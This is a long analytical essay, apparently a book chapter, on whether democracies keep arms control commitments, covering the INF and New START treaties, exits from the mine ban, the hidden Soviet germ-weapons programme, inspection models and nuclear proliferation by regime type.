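Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987. It banned every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019, but the order of events suggests that the case does not count against democracies.

According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned. The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in July 2014. Russia denied that such a missile existed. After the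 United States disclosed the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said its range was below 500 kilometres. American officials said Russia had already deployed it by then. Russia in turn accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles as well as the defensive missiles they were built for.

Trump said in October 2018 that he would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He also complained that it did not bind China. In December, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that Russia had violated the treaty, and Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched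 cruise missile from the same type of launcher that Russia had complained about.

Outsiders could not inspect the intelligence behind the American charge, though the Dutch government said its own sources confirmed the charge. If it is right, Russia broke the treaty at least a decade before the United States left it. Two administrations of opposing parties reached the same judgment about the missile, so turnover explains at most how and when the United States left. Other presidents might have kept negotiating, but probably none could have kept the treaty's benefits without Russian compliance.

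### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed both to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections. The next month Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, although the treaty has no provision for this. He said Russia would still respect the numerical limits.

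New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two governments did not reach an agreement, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, the date set by the 2021 extension. Neither side had withdrawn, though Russia had dismantled the treaty's checks while claiming to keep to its limits. A fixed term protects an agreement from some changes of government, but extending the agreement beyond that term requires both governments to be willing at the same time.

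### Democracies leave the mine ban

The exits from the Mine Ban Treaty are a clearer test of what elected governments do under threat. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's government followed in April. All five border Russia, which has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Their parliaments voted to leave within about ten weeks of one another.

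| | Vote in parliament, 2025 | For | Against | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April | 66 | 14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May | 107 | 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June | 81 | 1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June | 157 | 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June | 413 | 15 | 20 February 2026 |

In July 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. A new coalition came to power after an election and let the decision stand. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention.

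Unlike the American Congress in 2002, these parliaments could have kept their countries in, but they chose by enormous margins not to. The exits were caused by a change in the danger that nearly everyone perceived, not by a change of supporters, since majorities this large include both governing and opposition parties. This fits Nieman and Gibler's account much better than Tocqueville's. Perceived danger isn't the whole explanation, though, because Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay. Norway had hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, and its attachment may come from the kind of national self-image that the Frankfurt researchers found in the most active of their ten democracies.

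Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war remains a member until the war ends. This rule keeps members from dropping the ban when they most want mines. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for, and several members objected. Ukraine had already agreed in November 2024 to accept anti-personnel mines from the United States, which the ban forbids. So a country with an elected president broke a restriction fairly openly while fighting for its survival, and few of its allies seriously tried to penalize it.

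### Did voters want out?

If accountability to voters caused an exit, the public should have wanted it, or at least rewarded it. But most Americans seem to have opposed leaving the Iran deal. A CNN poll taken days before Trump announced the withdrawal found that 63 percent thought the country should stay in and 29 percent thought it should leave. Trump had promised during his campaign to end or renegotiate the deal, but voters choose a president for many reasons at once, so the people who elected him could give him the power to leave even if most of the country disagreed. The deal also never had majority support in Congress. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to proceed with a resolution against it, two short of the number they needed. Trump did not have to reverse a ratification because the deal had never been ratified.

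In the conference paper *Democracies Violating Commitments*, Khan (2008) argues that a democracy under serious threat behaves much like a dictatorship, since leaders can ignore or manipulate opinion and constitutions give them more freedom to act. The American exit from the ABM Treaty, three months after the attacks of September 2001, is consistent with that. Her main example, American plans for nuclear bunker-busting weapons, is weaker. She says the plans violated a commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the pledge not to use nuclear weapons against states without them appears in separate American statements, not in the treaty. Congress also refused to fund the weapon, and the administration gave up on it in 2005, so the legislature did restrain a president on security in this case.

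Elected legislators voted overwhelmingly to leave the mine-ban treaty, so accountability to voters did nothing to prevent the withdrawals. Voters may have judged, reasonably or not, that the ban made them less safe. A government that listens to voters will keep a restriction for as long as they value it, and a foreign partner needs to know how long that will be.

### An open exit and a secret breach

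Most of these exits were legal, and a country is usually better off if its partner leaves an agreement legally than if it violates the agreement in secret. Suppose a forbidden missile takes five years to build. If one side gives six months' notice and then starts work, the other can start at the same time and finish at about the same time. If one side starts in secret and the other finds out six years later, the first has its missiles before the second has begun. The United States publicly accused Russia over the 9M729 six years after the missile's first reported test.

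Advance notice of withdrawal helps less when a lead of a few months could be decisive, or when the partner has already given up something it cannot quickly recover. Open withdrawal can also damage an agreement more than secret cheating does. The ABM Treaty had only two sides, so it ended when the United States left. While the Soviet germ-weapons programme remained secret, the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention stayed bound by the ban and mostly kept to it.

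The Iran deal shows that openly withdrawing from an agreement can leave a partner in much the same position as breaching it. Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. The United States restored the sanctions within six months of leaving, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Washington said it had broken no treaty, because the deal was a political agreement. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the US withdrawal, then began to exceed them in stages, announcing each one in advance.

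## Whether violations can be hidden

Most governments that break an agreement try to hide it, though Iran exceeded the limits of its nuclear deal openly. Democracies should find violations harder to hide, because more people who don't answer to the leader can discover them and make them public.

### How secrets get out

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the US Army tested nerve gas. The Army denied responsibility, but the ranchers could talk to reporters and Utah officials could investigate for themselves. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a programme about chemical and biological weapons. Congressman Richard McCarthy saw it and began to question the Army in public. The tests broke no treaty, but a violation could have been exposed in the same way.

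Legislatures can demand documents and witnesses. In 1975 a Senate committee held a public hearing on a CIA scientist who had kept a small stock of toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed five years earlier. Published budgets let legislators and journalists ask what a new laboratory is for. Courts can order a government to hand over records when injured workers or neighbours sue, and employees can report their doubts to an inspector, a legislator or a newspaper.

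Classification weakens all of these channels. A government can hide a secret programme in the budget under a code name or inside another agency's total. The United States spent about 2 billion dollars on the first atomic bombs, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for. Legislators who receive a secret briefing usually can't check it with outside experts or tell voters about it. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, because the government said it contained military secrets. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. Employees who give classified papers to reporters risk prison, and without those papers reporters may not have enough evidence to publish a story.

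Whether a violation stays secret depends as much on how many people know about it as on how free they are to talk. Suppose 1,000 people know about a forbidden programme, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret for five years is then less than 1 percent (0.999^5000). If fear of the police cuts each person's yearly chance of exposing it to 1 in 100,000, the chance of five years' secrecy rises to 95 percent. A democracy can reach the same 95 percent by telling only ten people. On this reasoning, democracies can hide small violations about as well as dictatorships can, but only a dictatorship can expect to hide a large one for years.

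### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention did little to make cheating difficult. Britain had proposed a treaty that banned research on germ weapons and provided for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) recounts that the Americans and Soviets dropped both provisions before the convention opened for signature in April 1972. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

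A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its existing biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's count, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of germ-warfare agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind that any country has undertaken.

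Much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work took place at Biopreparat, a new organisation that claimed to do civilian research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. The Soviet Union had no independent newspapers or opposition legislators who could ask what its institutes were for.

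In the spring of 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores escaped over part of the city, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the story reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt linked to Soviet émigrés printed a short report that October and a fuller one early in 1980. American analysts then looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. They had missed this evidence earlier because they had not known what to look for.

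Washington made its suspicions about Sverdlovsk public in 1980, and the Soviet government kept foreign investigators out of the city. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on germ weapons, to review the evidence. He doubted the American explanation, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators including Meselson eventually found unsubstantiated. As late as 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence on Sverdlovsk supported the Soviet account, so open scientific debate, which usually helps correct a government's mistakes, helped the Soviet government maintain its lie.

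Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal Soviet papers that show how officials reacted. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a proposal to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and to exchange some information. The defence minister objected on 10 January because any exchange would contradict years of denials, and the Foreign Ministry gave way the next day.

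In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions over the next fourteen months when Western leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to close it. Shevardnadze's talking points for a meeting in August 1990 included the line "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew otherwise. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role is unclear before 15 May 1990, when a Politburo member sent him a misleading account of the programme. Both find that Soviet officials also lied to one another. That weakens the idea, which Jessica Weeks applied to failed threats, that a dictator's colleagues will know when he has broken his word, since they may know less than the generals do.

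The cover-up ended as the Soviet Union opened up. In 1990 Soviet magazines began to demand an investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of Russia, who had run the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President Bush that the American accusations were right. He repeated the admission in a Russian newspaper interview on 27 May, and said he had not spoken earlier because nobody had asked him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992), the interview attracted little notice until a Russian official pointed it out to an American reporter. Russia let Meselson's team into the city that summer. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military facility, and Meselson accepted that the germs had come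 from there.

The Soviet Union had been violating the convention for nearly 17 years by the time Yeltsin admitted it. An émigré newspaper, a defector and the collapse of the political system did more to expose the programme than any procedure in the convention. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let Americans and Britons visit its military laboratories, but talks on how to carry this out failed in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military sites were still closed. Zilinskas adds that high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

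### The American renunciation and the secret projects of 2001

In sharp contrast to the Soviet Union, the United States ended its offensive germ-weapons programme openly. Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, and the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Most of the documents that explain the decision are public.

Even so, parts of the American government undermined the message. The FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about weapons research through a double agent. After Nixon's announcement, they used him to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. From interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it had not influenced the Soviet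 decision to cheat. But it could have, and Congress and the public did not know about it.

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three more secrets in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) describes them. The Defense Department had built a small production plant in Nevada from commercial parts, apparently to see how easily others could do so and whether intelligence agencies could detect one. The plant had made only harmless substitutes. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. The Defense Department also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

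The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said lawyers had reviewed the work and Congress had received briefings. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

The convention's wording explains much of the disagreement. Its exception for protective work covers germs, in types and quantities that a member can justify, but not weapons or equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes or in war. The government therefore had a reasonable defence of the vaccine test. The bomb was harder to justify, because the government had to argue that a copy of a weapon, built for study and missing some parts, was not designed for hostile use. Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision* adds that the United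 States had left the bomb project out of the annual declarations that members make to reassure one another.

These projects were much smaller than Biopreparat, and there is no evidence that the United States meant to use germ weapons. But they show that a democracy can keep legally doubtful work secret for years, even when legislators have been informed. Exposure also did the government little harm. European governments said nothing in public, although one European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for others to pass off their own work as defence. A week after the story appeared, the attacks of 11 September drew attention away from it.

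In July 2001 the United States had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the stated reasons were that the checks might not catch cheats and could interfere with defensive research and expose companies' secrets. Some officials said the need to hide projects like the three in the Times was a significant reason, but Clarke denied any connection. The convention still has no inspectors, and members are debating how to strengthen it. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures should also cover attacks on agriculture and risks that AI makes possible.

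### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Closed states find it much harder to hide something the size of a large building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a missile defence of its interior. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984, and the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

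The Soviet government could deny the radar's purpose but not its existence, and the denial became awkward as Gorbachev's reforms progressed. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, arranged tours of top-secret weapons sites for American scientists and journalists, as the History News Network's *Classified Soviet documents published in English at National Security Archive website* recounts. American congressmen visited Krasnoyarsk in September 1987. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar openly violated the treaty, and the government later dismantled it.

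Less than a year after that speech, the same minister told the American secretary of state that the germ-weapons programme did not exist. Moscow's political openness had changed little in those months. The important difference was that everyone could see the radar, while the laboratories looked like ordinary ones from above.

### Destroying what a government declares

Chemical weapons, unlike germ weapons, are subject to international inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors can confirm that a declared shell was destroyed, but they have much more trouble confirming that a government declared all its shells.

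Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by early 2016 foreign governments and companies had destroyed them. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be linked to chemical weapons, far more than his government had declared.

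Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in September 2017. Five months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, had revealed in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 that his institute had developed new nerve agents. The authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. Although he made the disclosure before Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia did not declare the substances.

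Members can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. This might have helped, but no member is known to have demanded one. Governments may fear a retaliatory demand, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

### How much an inspection reveals

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing forbidden to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that they refuse because inspections also reveal other military secrets. An inspector looking for banned missiles at a base also learns where the guards stand, how many legal weapons the base holds and how well they work. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side does better by attacking or building its own weapons than by keeping the agreement.

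Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount that it applies to future gains, the first state keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheat is if the attempt succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose. It includes λ because the other side eventually learns of a successful attempt.

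This example uses invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10 and k = 1. If G is 30, the right side is 5, and τ must be at least 0.375. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 45, τ must be at least 0.75. The example also assumes that letting inspectors see enough to raise τ above 0.6 would expose a secretive state to attack, while an open state could safely go up to 0.9.

| | Detection needed | Secretive state can allow up to | Open state can allow up to |
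|---|---|---|---|
| Less valuable weapon (G = 30) | 0.375 | 0.6, so a deal is possible | 0.9, so a deal is possible |
| More valuable weapon (G = 45) | 0.75 | 0.6, so no deal is possible | 0.9, so a deal is possible |

The two sides can do without inspectors if satellites and spies alone can detect violations. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and the great powers never agreed on limits for air forces.

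Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors for years afterwards, partly because he feared that inspections would expose him to assassination. He lived in the palaces that inspectors suspected could hide forbidden work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

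### Whether openness helps

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be milder in a country with a free press where civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, because inspectors would learn little that outsiders don't already know. It should be worse where the army runs the factories and also keeps the ruler in power. They deduce this from their model, and their case studies do not test it statistically across regimes.

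Some of those cases show democracies behaving much as Saddam did. Britain opposed inspections between the wars because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the navy minister did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard". During negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. The 2001 decision on germ weapons followed similar reasoning. Openness is least helpful at the most important sites, because a free press does not reveal what is inside weapons laboratories.

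Openness may also weaken a democracy's bargaining position. If Moscow can learn much of what it needs from American newspapers and congressional hearings, it has less reason to admit inspectors in exchange for access to American sites.

Good verification can replace a great deal of trust. Coe and Vaynman argue that if one side would quickly detect any cheating, it doesn't matter whether the other has hostile aims. The United States and the Soviet Union made such detection possible for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, when they agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make such agreements possible, and that states expecting deception then choose intensive checks. So a rival may be worth approaching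 even when nobody trusts its government.

Verification works for large objects with few civilian uses. It works badly for germ weapons and would work badly for much of AI, where the forbidden activity is small, looks like ordinary research and can be moved. For such technologies, a partner still has to judge whether the other government would cheat if it could, and whether anyone inside the country would reveal it. And even the most intrusive inspections can't make other governments act on the findings, as Khan Shaykhun showed.

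### What the record leaves out

Researchers can count only the violations that somebody discovers. Suppose that democracies commit 10 violations and dictatorships commit 20, and that outsiders discover 80 percent of the democracies' violations but only 30 percent of the dictatorships'. Researchers would then count 8 violations by democracies and 6 by dictatorships, even though the dictatorships cheated twice as often. To correct the totals, they would need to know both discovery rates, which would require knowing how many violations nobody found.

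The Soviet record changed in this way. Someone compiling a list of treaty violations in 1978 would have had no good reason to include the germ-weapons programme. In 1985 they could have listed it as a disputed American accusation, and after 1992 as a certain violation dating back to 1975. There may be other programmes that no one yet has good reason to list.

Governments also keep some of the violations they discover secret. Publishing evidence may reveal a spy or a technique, and Coe and Vaynman note that it can make later cheating harder to detect. In 1990 Washington and London protested to Moscow in private. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, rivals appear to have committed fewer violations than American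 officials know about.

Secrecy can also make a closed state look less compliant than it is. In 2002 the United States wrongly concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes, and its analysts treated the lack of direct evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. A closed state that keeps its promises has trouble proving it, and may be recorded as a suspected violator. Comparisons between democracies and autocracies are therefore most reliable for conduct that neither can easily hide, such as withdrawing from a treaty or mistreating prisoners who later return home.

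## The record on nuclear weapons

A secret nuclear weapons programme eventually needs a reactor or an enrichment plant, and historians now know a good deal about most of the early programmes. Researchers can therefore ask which kinds of government wanted the bomb. Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, so researchers can also ask which kinds of government broke that promise.

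### Who seeks the bomb

Early statistical studies found that democracy had little effect on nuclear proliferation. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided proliferation into exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They found that a country's progress depended on its level of economic development, the threats it faced, whether a great power had promised to defend it, and its ties to the world economy. Democracy had no clear effect, according to the literature review in Way and Weeks (2012), *Making it Personal*. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke also found a negligible effect in 2007. But Matthew Kroenig found in 2009 that democracies were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and inferred that elected governments face more pressure from domestic groups that want them.

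These findings are less surprising given which countries have pursued nuclear weapons. By Singh and Way's updated dates, 19 countries have done so, and six were clearly democracies when they began: the United States, Britain, France, Israel, India and Australia. That proportion is close to the share of democracies among the world's states during the Cold War.

Democracy could plausibly either restrain or encourage a nuclear weapons programme. Open government makes it harder for scientists and officers to run a programme in secret, and citizens can campaign against one. But politicians can win votes by promising a bomb, as they did in India in 1998. A statistical effect near zero could mean that regime type is irrelevant or that these influences roughly cancel out.

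### Rulers without checks

Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks thought that earlier studies had missed an effect because they grouped all non-democracies together. Weeks had already shown that many dictators answer to powerful colleagues, while personalist rulers do not. *Making It Personal* (2014) reports that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. The January 2012 draft gives detailed figures, some of which may have changed before publication.

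The draft covers 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, it measures personalism with eight questions about each regime, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the top party committee was a rubber stamp. Stalin and Mao count as personalist, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. Since historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, Way and Weeks ran every analysis with two sets of dates.

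| Figures from the 2012 draft | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Same, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, leaving out very small economies | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Yearly risk of starting a programme, relative to others | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
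| Programme starts in the data | 17 | 15 |

Having 4.95 times the odds differs slightly from being 4.95 times as likely. If another kind of regime had a 2 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, a similar personalist regime would have about a 9 percent chance.

The risk of starting a programme is a more useful comparison here than years of pursuit, because counting years gives extra weight to slow failures. Libya, for example, never built a weapon but accounts for more than thirty years of pursuit by Singh and Way's dates. Personalist regimes were still more likely to start programmes, but the estimates are uncertain because so few countries have started one. If regime type made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2 to 9 times in 100, depending on the model.

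Way and Weeks deliberately left out several controls that other studies had used, and they explain why with an example from labour economics. Education raises people's earnings partly by getting them into better-paid occupations, so a study that compares only people in the same occupation will miss much of its effect. Similarly, personalist rulers get into more conflicts, and conflicts can make a bomb more attractive. A study that compares only countries with similar records of conflict would miss that part of the ruler's influence. In the draft's main models, Way and Weeks therefore measure danger by how many neighbours a country has, which a ruler can hardly change.

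The number of neighbours a country has is a crude measure of danger, because it makes Switzerland look about as threatened as Israel. If danger helps strongmen take power, as Nieman and Gibler's work on alliances suggests it might, a poor measure of danger could make personalism look more important than it is. Way and Weeks partly address this problem by replacing the number of neighbours with records of rivalries and military disputes. The link with personalism remained about as strong or became stronger. It also remained when they looked only at changes within each country over time.

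The draft's comparison of non-personalist dictatorships with democracies is less conclusive. The dictatorships' estimated odds of pursuing the bomb were about 1.5 or 1.9 times those of democracies, depending on the dates used, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference. So the draft gives no good evidence that democracies are less likely to pursue the bomb than party dictatorships or military juntas, nor does it show that they are equally likely to.

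### Why such rulers might want it

Way and Weeks argue that a personalist ruler wants the bomb partly to protect himself. A strong army might deter invaders, but its generals might also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he restricted communication between his senior officers, who could then barely plan together. A nuclear program carries less of this risk because its scientists command no troops. Such a ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the cost, and he can blame foreign enemies when sanctions make the country poorer. But their draft cites research in which sanctions were more likely to destabilise personalist rulers than other dictators, so these rulers may have more to lose from being caught than the argument suggests.

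If this account is right, foreign attempts to remove dictators can encourage others to build weapons. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain. Eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government publicly cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. The United States had not formally promised to leave him in power, but that may not matter to a dictator deciding whether to disarm.

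A leader's personal history may also matter. Former rebels seem more interested in nuclear weapons than other leaders are, perhaps because they are less willing to depend on foreign protectors. *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, a brief based on a study of 1,400 leaders, treats the leader as a separate cause alongside security and domestic politics. Some of the apparent effect of personalist institutions may therefore come from the kind of person who creates them.

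Regimes that want nuclear weapons are not always able to build them. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq and Libya closely, points out that some dictators' programmes failed spectacularly. She adds that many dictatorships are becoming personalist, so the regimes most likely to start a programme may be growing more common.

### Staying out or cheating

A government that wants nuclear weapons can refuse to join the NPT, or it can join and cheat. *Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian 2012) calls the first abstention and the second predation, and compares all the countries with active weapons programmes between 1968 and 2004.

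This comparison leaves out countries that never wanted a bomb, so it largely avoids the selection effect that makes treaty records misleading. In the invented example about ratification, unwilling democracies mostly stayed out of the treaty, while unwilling autocracies mostly signed and cheated. Fuhrmann and Berejikian tested a very similar assumption and found support for part of it. States whose executives faced greater constraints were less likely to cheat as members of the treaty, but electoral mandates did not appear to discourage insincere commitments.

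The result favours the explanation based on courts, legislatures and colleagues over the one based on voters. But it depends on very few countries. Way and Weeks list two sets of dates for nuclear programmes, and by these only 12 or 14 countries had a programme at any time in those years. A statistical model can count each year of a country's programme as a separate observation, but India in 1975 and India in 1976 are hardly independent evidence. Few of the countries were stable democracies, so reclassifying one or two might change the result.

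Abstention also gives other governments only part of what they want. They know that the abstaining state has made no commitment, and can prepare for a nuclear-armed neighbour or try to prevent one, but they still face the weapon.

### Known and suspected violators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects NPT members' nuclear sites, and its board decides whether a state has failed to comply. The first six states in this table are those the board has formally found in non-compliance. The evidence against the other four is weaker or concerns smaller breaches.

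| State | Joined NPT | Regime at the time | Secret or suspected work | Board's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Personalist | Tried to enrich uranium for a bomb | Non-compliance, 1991 |
| Romania | 1970 | Personalist | Separated a tiny amount of plutonium | Non-compliance, 1992 |
| North Korea | 1985 | Personalist | Concealed how much plutonium it had separated | Non-compliance, 1993 |
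| Libya | 1975 | Personalist | Bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design | Non-compliance, 2004 |
| Iran | 1970 | Authoritarian, with several centres of power | Hid enrichment work, later obstructed inspectors | Non-compliance, 2005 and 2025 |
| Syria | 1969 | Personalist | Built a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 | Non-compliance, 2011 |
| Taiwan | 1970 | One-party state | Worked towards separating plutonium | None |
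| Yugoslavia | 1970 | One-party state | Suspected weapons research | None |
| South Korea | 1975 | Dictatorship until 1987, then democracy | Weapons programme in the 1970s, small undeclared experiments as late as 2000 | None |
| Egypt | 1981 | Authoritarian | Undeclared experiments | None |

A finding of non-compliance usually concerns Article III of the treaty, under which members accept inspections, rather than Article II, which forbids them to make nuclear weapons. A state can hide a minor experiment without building a bomb. Carnegie Endowment (2009) proposed that members agree to presume a breach of Article II in the most serious cases of deliberate concealment. That would spare inspectors from proving what a government intended, which is often impossible. In June 2025 the board cited unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran and obstruction of its inspectors, as *Nuclear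 Deterrence in the Shadow of Preemption* recounts. The next day Israel, which has never joined the treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites.

Steven Miller and Scott Sagan argue that democracies' commitments to the treaty are more durable. If so, few members should have started secret weapons programmes while they were democracies, and the table contains no clear case of a member doing so. South Korea comes closest. In 2000, under an elected president, its scientists enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium without telling inspectors. Its government disclosed this in 2004 and said the scientists had acted on their own. The experiment was a breach, although it may have reflected curiosity more than policy and the amount of uranium was too small for a bomb.

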